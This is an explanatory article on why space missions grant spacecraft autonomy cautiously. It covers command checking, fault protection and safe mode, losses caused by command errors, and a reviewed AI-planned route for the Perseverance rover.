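# Why space missions grant onboard autonomy so cautiously

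## What does it mean for a spacecraft to decide for itself?

Most robotic spacecraft carry out instructions that people on Earth wrote hours or days earlier. Onboard autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to choose and carry out actions without waiting for instructions. Nearly every modern spacecraft has a little of it. For example, if a probe's solar panels stop facing the Sun, its computer turns them back without a command from Earth, because the batteries could run flat before one arrived. Few spacecraft go much further and choose their own observations or plan their own schedules, though some missions have flown software that does so.

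Engineers disagree about why missions grant autonomy so cautiously. In a technology roadmap for robotics and autonomous systems, NASA (2015) mainly blamed limited onboard computing power and storage, and the difficulty of extending the software to complicated situations with unforeseen faults. In *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020) blamed institutions. They wrote that NASA's flagship and competitively selected missions still do not regularly use autonomous functions that have worked in flight and offer high value for their risk. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know how people run a spacecraft now and which decisions they would hand over to it.

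### The control loop

Operators ordinarily run a spacecraft in a loop. The spacecraft sends data to Earth by radio (the downlink), and a team there assesses the spacecraft's state and checks whether the last instructions worked. The team then plans the next activities, checks the plan and writes it as a command sequence, a list of commands that usually have set times. The team sends up the sequence (the uplink), the spacecraft executes it in order, and the next downlink brings the results. Operators call this having the ground in the loop, meaning that people review the spacecraft's state and approve its next actions before anything new happens.

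On Mars the loop usually runs once per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes how scientists decide exactly which observations they want while engineers run simulations to find out which are feasible and how many will fit. Once the plan looks safe for the rover, the engineers translate every activity into commands. According to *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018), strategic planners for the Curiosity rover look a few weeks to a few months ahead and choose sites mainly from orbital data, while tactical planners start each day from the rover's latest state and adjust the next sequence to it.

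Under what NASA calls supervisory control, a rover works alone for long stretches, following a list of commands. Under manual control, an operator steers the machine directly, for instance with a joystick. The list usually has fixed logic and a few contingencies that the team planned in advance. If a command fails, the spacecraft abandons the rest of the sequence, and every later activity waits until the next communication with Earth. To guard against this, planners assume the worst case for each step. If a drive might take 40 to 90 minutes, for example, they allow 90, and the rover sits idle for the remaining time if it finishes early.

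### Distance and waiting

Light time is how long a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft. Mars is on average about 225 million km away, and radio waves travel 299,792 km per second, so a signal takes about 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, to get there. A question and its answer take 25 minutes. When Mars is roughly at its farthest, 400 million km away, a signal takes 22 minutes each way. If distance were the only obstacle, a team could still exchange messages with Mars more than 50 times a day at the average distance.

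Waiting for a contact window usually adds more delay than the light time. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026) describes how Curiosity and the newer Perseverance return most of their data. The rover transmits to a science orbiter during a brief pass overhead. The orbiter stores the data and later forwards them to the Deep Space Network, a set of antennas in California, Spain and Australia that many interplanetary missions share. Relay contacts come roughly a dozen times a week, or about one every 14 hours. If something happens at a random moment, the rover therefore waits about seven hours on average before it can send the news from the Martian surface, more than thirty times the light time.

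Perseverance can also transmit directly to Earth, but only at hundreds of bits per second, compared with up to 2 million to an orbiter. A one-megabyte picture takes about four and a half hours to send to Earth at 500 bits per second, and four seconds to send to the orbiter at the maximum rate.

Spacecraft in open space also go without contact. For the ten-year cruise of a proposed lander, *Mercury Lander* (2021) plans three eight-hour antenna sessions a week, which would leave 48-hour gaps if evenly spaced. It also plans continuous coverage from a day before each large manoeuvre to a day after it, so some of the time without contact results from how missions share antenna time. More antenna time would not close every gap. Amini and colleagues point out that the lander would have to operate through the Mercury night during six weeks with no ground contact at all.

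Work on the ground also takes time. In 2019 the mission that would land Perseverance was aiming for a five-hour operational timeline, long enough for a signal to make twelve round trips to Mars. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes even that target as out of reach with the manual commanding then in use. European orbiters are planned much further ahead. *First year of coordinated science observations by Mars Express and ExoMars 2016* (2020) describes the schedule for two of them at Mars: planners compute joint observing opportunities about six months ahead, settle observations in 28-day blocks about three months ahead, and confirm detailed instrument commands in weekly rounds, ten days before uplink. This schedule does little harm when planning around an orbiter's predictable path, but it is too slow for events that start without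 notice. A mission that must respond faster than people on the ground can receive data, plan and send commands has to leave some decisions to the spacecraft.

### What counts as autonomy

NASA defined autonomy in 2015 as "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control". NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) repeats the wording and distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, whose methods it may use, and from automation, on which it often builds. In an August 2018 presentation, NASA said that autonomy differs from automation because it involves self-direction. An automated machine follows instructions that somebody planned beforehand, so a system can be automated without being autonomous.

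European engineers define autonomy differently, by time alone. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, writes the common standards for European missions. Its *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025) defines onboard autonomy as the capability to manage normal or contingency operations without intervention from the ground for a given period. ECSS expects a deep-space craft to keep up normal operations without contact for typically ten days, plus the longest period when the Sun interferes with the radio link. A spacecraft with a long enough list of stored commands can do this without making any choices about its mission. It is autonomous for those days under the European definition but merely automated under NASA's 2018 reading.

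Much of the software on board a spacecraft performs automatic control, which keeps a quantity at a value people have set. A thermostat does this, and so does attitude control, which compares the spacecraft's direction with the commanded one and corrects the difference. ECSS describes such a function as a set of measurements and responses related by a rule, and both the rule and the goal come from the ground.

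Fault protection detects a failure, isolates it and responds. European standards call it FDIR, for failure detection, isolation and recovery. On NASA spacecraft, according to the 2015 roadmap, it has mostly run a fixed response when a reading crosses a local threshold, using logic that engineers test exhaustively before launch. The broadest response is safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft maintains power, temperature and radio contact and waits for instructions from Earth. Fault protection can overrule the day's plan, but in this form it does not write a new one.

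A spacecraft decides for itself when its flight software (the programs running on its own computers) includes a planner that chooses which activities to run and when, within limits set on the ground. The planner has to weigh activities against one another because they compete for power, memory and time on the radio link. ADE's *Autonomy in Space Systems*, a web page from a European robotics project, describes the consequence that troubles operators most: when they send a high-level command into an environment they know only partly, they cannot say precisely which low-level commands will follow.

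These functions overlap. NASA's taxonomy has an entry for fault response but also gives it as an example of reactive control, and it puts rescheduling after a fault under planning. A rover that steers around rocks is making a choice within one subsystem, which NASA calls local autonomy. NASA uses "system-level autonomy" only for software that manages actions and constraints across subsystems. Most of the hesitation over onboard autonomy concerns the system-level kind.

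### The European scale

ECSS grades autonomy in two tables, one for carrying out the mission and one for handling its data.

| Level | Description | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Control from the ground, with limited onboard capability for safety issues | Real-time control of normal operations; deferred commands for safety only |
| E2 | Onboard execution of operations that the ground has planned and defined | Storage of deferred commands in an onboard scheduler |
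| E3 | Onboard execution of adaptive operations | Operations triggered by events; onboard control procedures |
| E4 | Onboard execution of goal-oriented operations | Goal-oriented replanning of the mission |
| D1 | Storage of essential data after a ground outage or a failure | Storage and retrieval of event reports; storage management |
| D2 | Storage of all mission data, whether or not the ground is available | As D1, plus storage and retrieval of all mission data |

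Suppose an orbiter's team wants pictures of an eruption on Io, a volcanic moon of Jupiter. Amini and colleagues write that a mapping spacecraft could detect Io's plumes and follow up on them by itself, the way NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite picked out new targets on Earth.

At E1, controllers watch the pictures arrive, notice a plume and command the camera to turn towards it. The spacecraft stores only safety commands on board. E1 suits a satellite in view of a ground station. At Jupiter, a signal takes more than half an hour each way, so the camera would turn more than an hour after it photographed the plume.

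At E2, the team works out when the orbiter will pass a promising volcano and loads a timetable: turn at 14:02, expose at 14:05, turn back at 14:10. The spacecraft follows it whether or not anything is erupting. The previous edition, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), used the term "time-based commands" at this level. The new term, "deferred commands", also covers commands that wait for a position instead of a time. These help with aiming, but they still run if the volcano is quiet. NASA's 2015 account of fixed, time-based sequences suggests that the ordinary mission operates at E2.

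At E3 the spacecraft reacts to events, but people have written both the trigger and the response. Its software compares each new image with a brightness threshold, and a reading above the threshold starts a stored procedure that points the camera and takes a burst of close-ups. If the plume appears during a transmission to Earth, a priority set beforehand determines what the spacecraft does.

At E4, the team sends goals: photograph eruptions and finish the map, without letting the battery drop below a certain charge. The onboard planner works out the commands. When a plume appears, it might give up one strip of the map, postpone a transmission and schedule a second look on the next orbit, all without anyone on Earth writing that sequence. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), which builds on the operations concept of NASA's Europa Clipper, scientists, engineers and operators begin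 each planning cycle by revisiting the goals for the next flyby in light of the latest data. Under the ECSS standard, they can still switch off any autonomous function.

A spacecraft at data level D1 keeps event reports and other essential data through an outage, so it could later report that it had detected a plume, but it might have nowhere to store the images. It needs D2 to store everything until the next contact. A science team therefore gains little from moving from E2 to E3 or E4 if the spacecraft works out of contact and has only D1 storage.

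The 2008 edition also had a table for fault management. At level F1, a spacecraft responds to an onboard failure by reporting the anomaly, isolating the failed equipment and entering a safe state. At F2, it also re-establishes normal operations and resumes producing mission data. ECSS removed this table in the 2025 revision, so F1 and F2 grades now refer to a superseded edition. The change log includes no reason specific to the fault levels. The old text tied the recovery of failed functions to F2, while the new text mentions recovery "in some cases" and replaces the separate clauses for the two levels with one list of fault-management requirements. The new edition keeps the idea behind F2 by requiring normal operations to continue through failures that the design can absorb.

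Giving a spacecraft a single autonomy level can also mislead, because its autonomy can vary by task. A rover may choose its own path between rocks while following a daily schedule written by people. The levels also don't measure how much work people still have to do. NASA suggested measuring that by the number of people needed to operate a system, the average time between their interventions, and the number of functions the system performs per intervention.

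The scale's larger omission is that it doesn't account for the consequences of an error, which can be far worse in a modest function than in an advanced one. A different part of the ECSS standard sorts functions by the harm they can do. A mission-critical function can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong time, while a locally critical one damages nothing beyond its own local functions. ECSS does not combine this sorting with the E levels. An engine burn run from a stored timetable is only E2, yet a wrong number in the timetable can make the spacecraft miss its planet. A planner that may only choose where to point a camera is E4, but as long as its limits hold, the worst it can do is fill the memory with uninteresting pictures.

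## What must a command pass before it is sent?

Since one wrong number can end a mission, operations teams check every command sequence before they send it. Software compares the commands with written limits, a simulation predicts what the spacecraft will do with them, and people read the result and approve it. Anyone who wants a spacecraft to choose its own actions has to show that those choices would be about as safe as commands checked this way. It is hard to establish how safe the checked commands are, and teams on Earth have disabled working spacecraft by mistake.

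### Flight rules

A flight rule is a written limit on what operators may command a spacecraft to do, and a mission can have anywhere from hundreds to thousands of them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has software that checks command sequences against these rules. According to the documentation for *FRESH*, one such program, some rules work around faults that engineers found during development and did not fully fix before launch. Others cover design quirks that the team decided to accept, or prohibit ways of operating the spacecraft that the team wants to avoid for other reasons.

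Software can at least partly check nearly all of them, because they follow a few patterns:

- Do not send command X in condition Y.
- Do not send command X with certain arguments (the values that go with a command, such as a distance) in condition Y.
- Do not send command X within so many seconds of command Z in condition Y.

Early in the mission, Perseverance's operators could not command a drive until they had received the data showing where the rover was (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover’s Strategic Planning Process*). Curiosity's operators check that each command sequence is compatible with the version of the flight software on the rover.

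Some rules settle conflicts between other rules. In NASA's *STS-120 Flight Rules* (2007), written for one Space Shuttle flight to the International Space Station, any rule that conflicts with the three general volumes overrides them, as a waiver for that flight only. The "appropriate authorities" approved every rule in the volume, so these exceptions went through the same approval as any other rule. For crewed flights, NASA's mission operations staff wrote the rules before launch, starting from the manufacturer's limits and adding others that they agreed on with partners. On robotic missions, the project's own team writes and edits the rules.

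FRESH filters the thousands of rules that nobody has time to check by hand each day. If a rule forbids a command under a certain condition, and that command appears nowhere in the day's sequences, FRESH can clear the rule without evaluating the condition. According to JPL, this often leaves 20 to 50 rules for people to judge. Many of those depend on facts that someone on the team knows immediately, such as whether the spacecraft is in safe mode. FRESH does not simulate anything, though, and it reads the times in only one sequence at a time, so it can miss conflicts between commands in sequences that run in parallel.

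Automatic checks also produce false alarms. *Command Errors*, a guide to the design of ground systems, explains that when mistakes have serious consequences, teams prefer a check that flags too much over one that misses something. Operators then spend their time dismissing warnings, which can become a habit. Curiosity's team had seen false warnings that sequences did not match the rover's flight software. After the team changed that software, the same warnings were correct.

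### From request to uplink

Suppose Perseverance's scientists want the rover to drive to an outcrop and photograph it. If enough data have arrived from the previous sol, the team fits the drive and the pictures into a plan that accounts for time of day, power, data volume and relay orbiter passes.

When several specialists write the commands, they usually agree beforehand on a skeleton plan that settles where the spacecraft will point and who may use how much power. They can then work separately with less risk of a clash. The first checks on their files are simple and fast, and confirm that each command exists, that the mission has approved it for use, and that it has the right number of arguments, each of the right type and within the permitted range. The files are then checked against the flight rules.

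These checks cannot catch a valid command that differs from what its author intended. If a planner means to turn the rover by 140 degrees but types 40, both values may be within range. To catch such a mistake, somebody has to run the sequence in a test, and the author has to compare the predicted result with what they wanted. The team can run it on a model of the spacecraft's behaviour, a model of its power and memory, the real flight software on a computer on Earth, or a testbed with copies of the flight hardware.

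Every day, the team of InSight, a NASA lander on Mars, modelled the lander's commands, reviewed the output, corrected errors, and then modelled and reviewed the new version. *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling* reports that the team could not review all of the model's output in the time available. The team therefore built condensed summaries for the reviewers, so the people who approved a sequence relied on software to pick out what they needed to see.

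At the end of a Perseverance planning day, the team locks the plan and reviews it once more in a final meeting. Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator, reported that her work as note-taker ended about six hours after planning began. Other team members then send the whole day's sequences to the rover as one bundle.

Plans sometimes change after approval, perhaps because new data show that the spacecraft is not in the state the team predicted. The safest response is to repeat every check on the new file. Teams may skip some checks if the change is small, which saves time but relies on someone judging correctly what the change can affect. Teams also save work by checking a sequence exhaustively once and reusing it. They need to record the conditions under which the sequence is safe, because one that worked last month may be wrong for the spacecraft's present state.

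A plan can pass every check and still not go as intended. Sun and colleagues counted the sols on which a problem delayed progress, such as a drive stopping early, an instrument failing or the Deep Space Network not transmitting the plan. Over Perseverance's first three science campaigns, these came to 160 of 729 sols, or 22%. The planners had set aside 93 sols for such delays. Few of the 160 may have involved a wrong command, since the count includes equipment trouble and difficult ground. But the checks on Earth depend on predictions about Mars, which were often wrong.

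### A route planned by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, choose the waypoints for two of the Perseverance rover's drives. Human drivers normally do this step of the process. They plan the route by studying images and terrain data and marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance steers around obstacles between waypoints with its own navigation software.

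JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's usual language.

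The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (readings a rover sends back about itself). Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The engineers also changed the route. Anthropic says they found that it needed only minor changes, and gives the example of a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images that the model had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than the model had. JPL mentions no changes in its announcement, and writes in the summary that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". If Anthropic's account is right, that describes the first draft and not the route that Perseverance received. The word "minor" comes from Anthropic, which made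 the model, and neither organisation has published the two versions side by side.

The demonstration did not make the rover more autonomous. The AI replaced a human planner on Earth, and its output still had to pass the simulation and the engineers' review before uplink. These checks limit the harm a poor route can do, because people can reject it before it reaches Mars. Because planning stays on Earth, the delays described earlier remain, although the engineers expect to halve the time they spend on route planning. Two successful drives show that the model can produce a usable route, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would produce a dangerous one. Anthropic describes only one correction, and the drivers who made it had better pictures than the model.

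### Losses caused by commands from Earth

Keeping people in charge of every command does not rule out fatal mistakes. Controllers lost the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on its way to Mars after sending it a software upload with an error in a single character on 29 August 1988. Roald Sagdeev, the head of the institute responsible for the probe, described the error as an accidental omission, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that October. The upload switched off the system that controlled which way the spacecraft pointed. According to The Space Review, an online spaceflight magazine, engineers would do this only during tests on the ground, and the onboard operating system lacked safeguards to prevent it in flight. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun and the batteries drained. Controllers discovered the problem when the probe missed a communications session on 2 September.

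It took both a typing error on Earth and an onboard system that accepted it to lose Phobos 1. Checking for commands that the mission has not approved is meant to catch this sort of mistake.

A chain of errors ended the mission of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the errors back to September 2005. Operators updated a setting for the main antenna on two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The resulting difference was too small to matter in itself, but the team later noticed it in a readout of the onboard memory and decided to make the two values match. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

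That command disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the setting for where the antenna would point in an emergency. Neither error had any visible effect for five months. Then, on 2 November, the team sent a routine command to move the arrays, and one ran against its mechanical stop. The fault protection registered a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into its contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed one battery directly to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the charging current. The other battery could not carry the full load.

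Controllers had little chance to intervene. During a 13-minute contact that day, the spacecraft reported many alarms, but its data gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, they could not detect its normal signal because the second damaged setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were not adequate to catch the errors. NASA had cut budget and staff as it extended the mission, its usual practice with long-lived spacecraft. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also criticized the design of the onboard fault protection, which had moved the spacecraft into an orientation that overheated the battery. This loss began with a bad command,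 but other missions have failed mainly because [onboard software acted on wrong data](#).

In 2023, a faulty command nearly caused a long loss of contact with Voyager 2, even though the team had already found the error. Controllers had prepared the command to finely adjust the antenna's direction. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told the science magazine Cosmos that the team found a wrong parameter during a review and rebuilt the command correctly. Then they accidentally sent the earlier version. On 21 July the antenna turned two degrees away from Earth, and contact stopped.

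Voyager 2 periodically resets its own orientation, which gave the team a fallback, but JPL said at the time that the next reset was not due until mid-October. The controllers did not want to wait, so they used a powerful transmission from Canberra to tell the spacecraft to point its antenna back at Earth. At a distance of 19.9 billion km, the signal took 18.5 hours each way, so they waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. NASA (2023) announced on 4 August that it had restored full communications.

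Mistakes like these are common enough that NASA designs for them. Under *HR-33*, a requirement in its human-rating standards, a space system must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe. Operators include people in control centres.

### How often commands are wrong

Famous losses are poor evidence of how often people make mistakes, because nobody writes a report about the thousands of commands that work. JPL has studied the question more systematically. It calls the mistakes command file errors, after the files that carry commands to a spacecraft. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) defines one as an error in a file that the team sent, an error in the process of preparing and delivering it, or a failure to send a file that the spacecraft should have received. An error counts whatever its consequences, so the one Mars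 Global Surveyor's team made in June 2006 would have counted even if the spacecraft had survived.

Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* treats each command file as having some probability of containing an error. If a team sends *n* files in a month and that probability is *p*, the team should expect *np* errors. Unfamiliar operations, such as those in the first months of a flight, raise *p* by half. In an invented example, a team that sends 40 files a month with a 1% chance of error in each should expect 0.4 errors and has a 33% chance of making at least one. In a month of unfamiliar operations, that chance rises to 45%.

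For one JPL project, a more detailed model estimated the probability of a command error at 1.65% on average, 1.84% early in the mission or during critical events, and 0.78% during cruise. The model calculates these figures by linking errors to causes such as training, workload and the quality of simulations, so they are not a count of mistakes across JPL's missions.

Meshkat also compared the model's assumptions with mission records. The number of errors in a month correlated more strongly with the number of files sent (0.57) than with the number of individual commands (0.31). The number of files and the novelty of the work together explained about 40% of the variation in errors, but their effects are hard to separate because teams also send more files when the work is new. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) reports that most errors combine a human mistake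 with a weakness in the hardware, software or procedures.

*Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* reports that JPL analysts reviewed 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions, covering 1977 to 1991, and classified 38% of the errors as human. This figure is a share of errors, so it cannot be converted into a rate per command.

Better procedures reduce command errors but have not eliminated them. After a run of command errors on four missions, JPL reviewed its whole uplink process and made nine recommendations, which NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005) credits with lowering the error rate on later missions. One of the two most important was to give every command a unique and clear identifier. Mars Global Surveyor was among the four missions that prompted the review, but the chain of errors that ended it began six months after NASA published the document.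 Voyager 2's controllers confused two versions of a command 18 years after the document came out.

### Human review as a baseline

Mission managers should therefore judge an onboard planner against ground teams, who also make mistakes, rather than require it to be perfect. This comparison is hard to make in numbers because JPL's error rates include harmless slips, while managers deciding whether to trust a planner care mostly about serious damage. Planners also haven't flown on enough missions to produce a comparable error rate.

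The three cases also support onboard autonomy less than they seem to. A missing character, a wrong address and an old version of a file are clerical errors. None came from a person misjudging what the spacecraft should do, which is the decision a planner would take over. Better checking software on the ground might have caught all three while leaving people in charge. People did reasonably well where judgement was involved, as when Voyager's reviewers noticed the wrong parameter and Perseverance's drivers noticed the sand ripples.

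Operators would still send goals and limits to a spacecraft with an onboard planner, and they could get those wrong too. *Command Errors* points out that an autonomous spacecraft can take over some responsibility for its own safety, but the ground team still has to establish that it will behave as the operators intended. That requires simulating a representative range of the decisions the spacecraft might make, which is [much harder](#) than testing a fixed list of commands.

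A planner might still reduce errors by letting a team send fewer files, since errors rise with the number of files. But the operations would be unfamiliar at first, which raises the risk for each file by half in Meshkat's model.

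## What may a spacecraft do alone when something breaks?

Even operators who check every command before sending it let a spacecraft act on its own when its equipment fails. Fault protection can switch off instruments, replace a faulty unit with its backup, turn the spacecraft and cancel the day's plan before anyone on Earth knows something is wrong. Teams allow this because they set its triggers and limits in advance.

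### From a bad reading to safe mode

Fault protection begins with monitors, small pieces of software that each read one measurement, such as a temperature or a voltage, at regular intervals and compare it with a threshold. The software normally starts a response only after a preset number of readings in a row, called the persistence count, fall beyond the threshold. Each response is a fixed list of commands that engineers wrote in advance. The first response usually affects only the part that seems to have failed. If the trouble continues, the software escalates to responses that affect more of the spacecraft, with safe mode as the last.

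Take an invented orbiter whose battery normally supplies 28 volts. A monitor reads the voltage once a second, and the team has set three rules:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 26 volts for three readings in a row | Switch off the camera |
| Still below 26 volts ten minutes later | Switch to the backup charging unit |
| Below 24 volts for three readings in a row, at any time | Enter safe mode |

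One day a heater switches on and the voltage dips to 25.8 volts for two seconds. The monitor counts two low readings, then gets a normal one and resets its count to zero. A week later the unit that charges the battery fails. The voltage drops to 25.9 volts and stays there for three readings, so the software switches off the camera. The battery still drains, but more slowly, and ten minutes later the software switches to the backup charging unit. The battery recovers, and the mission loses only some pictures.

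If the solar panels had drifted away from the Sun instead, neither charging unit would have had any power. The voltage would have fallen below 24 volts, and the spacecraft would have entered safe mode. It would have abandoned its stored commands, shut down all nonessential equipment, turned its panels to the Sun and transmitted through an antenna with a beam wide enough to reach Earth without precise pointing.

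The persistence count filters out random errors. Suppose electrical noise spoils one reading in a thousand. At one reading a second, a monitor that reacted to single readings would raise about 86 false alarms a day. Three bad readings in a row would occur by chance about once in 32 years, and waiting for them delays the response by only two seconds. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a broken sensor can deliver the same wrong number indefinitely, and counting readings won't filter that out. Japan's Hitomi telescope broke up in 2016 after its software reacted to a rotation that existed only in its data.

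### Why teams accept these responses

The 2025 edition of the European (ECSS) operability standard turns much of this caution into requirements. It forbids a parameter monitor from triggering on a single sample, and suggests using consecutive samples or redundant readings instead. It also requires failure detection to be independent of the normal control functions, for example by using different sensors. This independence offers some protection against a broken sensor, which checking consecutive samples can't provide.

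People on the ground must be able to enable and disable each autonomous function, except for passive hardware such as fuses. In normal operations, a function they disable must stay disabled until they enable it again. They must also be able to change the thresholds by command. A team that finds a badly set monitor can therefore correct it or turn it off before it causes another false alarm.

When a monitor triggers a response, the spacecraft has to end up in a deterministic configuration, meaning one that engineers can know beforehand. ECSS also tells designers to keep the number of safe configurations to a minimum. This makes test results easy to judge. Safe mode has to work from any possible initial condition, so engineers may have to test it from thousands of starting points, but they look for the same stable state at the end each time. If they tested a planner from the same starting points,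 they might have to judge thousands of different plans.

Fault protection can leave a spacecraft in a state that is predictable and still bad. Mars Global Surveyor's fault protection put the spacecraft into a mode that engineers had designed, but in doing so it turned a battery towards the Sun. Although ECSS requires a spacecraft to remain safe even if a recovery action fails, designers can only meet that requirement for failures they anticipate.

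Safe mode also gives people time. If a spacecraft draws 300 watts from a battery that holds 600 watt-hours, the battery is empty in two hours. At Jupiter, a single exchange of signals with Earth would take more than half of that time, even if an antenna were ready and the team knew what to do. ECSS requires a spacecraft to survive in safe mode without ground contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep space, it recommends at least ten days more than the longest interruption in contact caused by the Sun.

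Sometimes a spacecraft cannot reach safe mode, for instance because a solar flare has disrupted its star trackers (cameras that work out its orientation from the stars) or several units have failed at once. ECSS then expects it to fall back to survival mode, in which it stays safe but may lose continuous radio contact. It keeps trying to return to safe mode unless ground controllers have disabled that transition.

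ECSS arranges fault protection as a hierarchy in which each level passes the failures it can't handle to the level above, and the highest level is the ground. Recovery from safe mode must take place under ground control. Once people have isolated the suspect equipment and given the command, the spacecraft completes the return to normal operations by itself.

### How often spacecraft stop

The best published figures come from a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with NASA's Galileo, launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) fitted statistical curves to these data in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*. Their model gives an average of 245 days between entries and about 56 hours per recovery, so a typical spacecraft spends roughly 1% of its time recovering from safe mode.

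The averages hide a lot of variation. For the time between entries, Pujari and colleagues used a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for failures. The probability that the next entry comes within *t* days is

1 − exp[−(*t*/228)^0.87]

This gives a 50% chance of another entry within about 150 days and an 80% chance within 400. Because the exponent is below 1, the risk is highest just after the previous entry and then declines, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean the same risk every day. The decline could mean teams sometimes return a spacecraft to service with the underlying fault still there. It could also result from pooling reliable spacecraft with unreliable ones, since the unreliable ones supply most of the short gaps.

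Most recoveries from safe mode take a few days at most, and about 75% take no more than 72 hours by the model's estimate. About one in twenty falls in a separate cluster at around nine days. These figures are rougher than the ones for frequency because missions recorded recoveries less consistently. The researchers also assumed that no safe-mode entry caused another, which they admit may be unrealistic.

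Pujari and colleagues then simulated a proposed Mars orbiter's six-year mission a million times, with one radio contact every three days. The simulation added the wait until the next contact, when the team would learn of the problem. In 99.7% of the simulated missions, the orbiter lost no more than about 82 to 85 days, or just under 4% of its time. Teams can plan for losses of this size. The engineers of NASA's Kepler space telescope, for example, allowed for losing up to 12 days of science a year to safe mode.

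### Four lost days on the way to Ceres

The timing of a stop can matter more than its length. On 11 September 2014, NASA's Dawn probe was flying to the dwarf planet Ceres using an ion engine, which produces very weak thrust for months on end. In *Dawn Journal* (2014), Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, describes how a particle of radiation struck the electronics that controlled the engine's xenon supply, and the valves stopped responding. Over more than an hour, the pressure in the engine fell to its permitted minimum. The engine's controller then shut it down in an orderly way and signalled the main computer, which stopped other activities and turned the main antenna towards Earth.

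Up to then, events had unfolded almost exactly as they did after a similar strike in 2011, when the team restored normal operations within hours. This time a second fault, probably from the same burst of radiation, made Dawn drift out of position, ten times more slowly than a clock's hour hand moves. Another monitor detected the drift and triggered a deeper safe mode, in which the spacecraft pointed at the Sun and used an auxiliary antenna.

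This kept Dawn safe but made it hard to diagnose. The auxiliary antenna sent data about a thousand times more slowly than a 1990s dial-up modem, and sending a question and getting the answer took 53 minutes. Engineers hoped the switch to safe mode had also fixed the drift, but by late Friday, the day after the strike, they knew it hadn't. On Saturday they restarted the part of the software they suspected, without success. Just after midnight, almost 70 hours after the strike, they rebooted the main computer, and that worked. Dawn resumed thrusting on Monday, having lost about 95 hours of thrust time.

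Amini and colleagues report that these four days delayed the first planned orbit at Ceres by 26 days, and that a projected loss of seven days could have delayed it by about 50. A weak engine cannot make up for lost time by pushing harder. The spacecraft has kept moving in the meantime, so the team has to redesign all the later thrusting, and the new route may take much longer.

The length of the delay depends on the plan it is compared with. On 16 September JPL expected Dawn to enter orbit in April 2015, about a month late, according to *Dawn operating normally after safe mode triggered* (2014). By the end of October, Rayman gave 6 March for arrival and about 22 April for the first observation orbit, within a week of the schedule from a year earlier. Planners had gained several weeks through improvements made during 2014, so the lost thrust seems to have used up margin the mission would otherwise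 have kept.

Other missions with ion engines have to build in such a margin from the start. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that a safe mode during scheduled thrusting can end a mission if too little time or fuel remains, especially before a flyby. Designers therefore add periods of coasting or plan to run the engine for only part of the available time, so a mission can lose thrusting time even if its spacecraft never enters safe mode. *MASTO* (2026), which proposes another way to plan routes around such interruptions, calls these methods effective but says they can be conservative.

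NASA's New Horizons probe could not postpone its flyby of Pluto. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby, its main computer became overloaded. Fault protection switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft into safe mode and signalled Earth, and controllers regained contact after 81 minutes. NASA traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands, which had the computer compressing images while it was storing the flyby commands. Signals took nine hours to make the round trip, and the team resumed science operations on 7 July. If the same thing had happened a week later, the probe could have passed Pluto in safe mode.

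### When stopping is the greater danger

Safe mode helps only if the spacecraft can safely wait. A probe arriving at a planet usually moves too fast for the planet's gravity to capture it, so it has to fire its engine near its closest approach to slow down. If the engine stops early, the probe may fly past. Japan's Akatsuki lost its chance to orbit Venus this way in December 2010 and had to wait five years for another. Controllers on Earth can't rescue a burn like this. At Jupiter, for example, it could end before the signal that it had started reached Earth.

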